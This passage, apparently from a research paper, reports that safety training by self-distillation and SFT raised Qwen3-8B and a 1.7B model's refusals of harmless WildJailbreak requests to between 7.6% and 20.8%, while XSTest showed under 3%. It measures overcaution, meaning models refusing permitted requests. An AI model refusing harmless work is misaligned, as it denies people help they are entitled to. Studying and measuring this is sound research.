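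The extra safety came with more refusals of harmless requests in WildJailbreak. For Qwen3-8B, the refusal rate rose from 0.5% to 11.3% after self-distillation and to 14.9% after SFT. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it rose from zero to 20.8% after self-distillation, but only to 7.6% after SFT. On XSTest, neither method raised refusals above 3% in these two models, so measuring over-refusal only there would have missed most of the increase.
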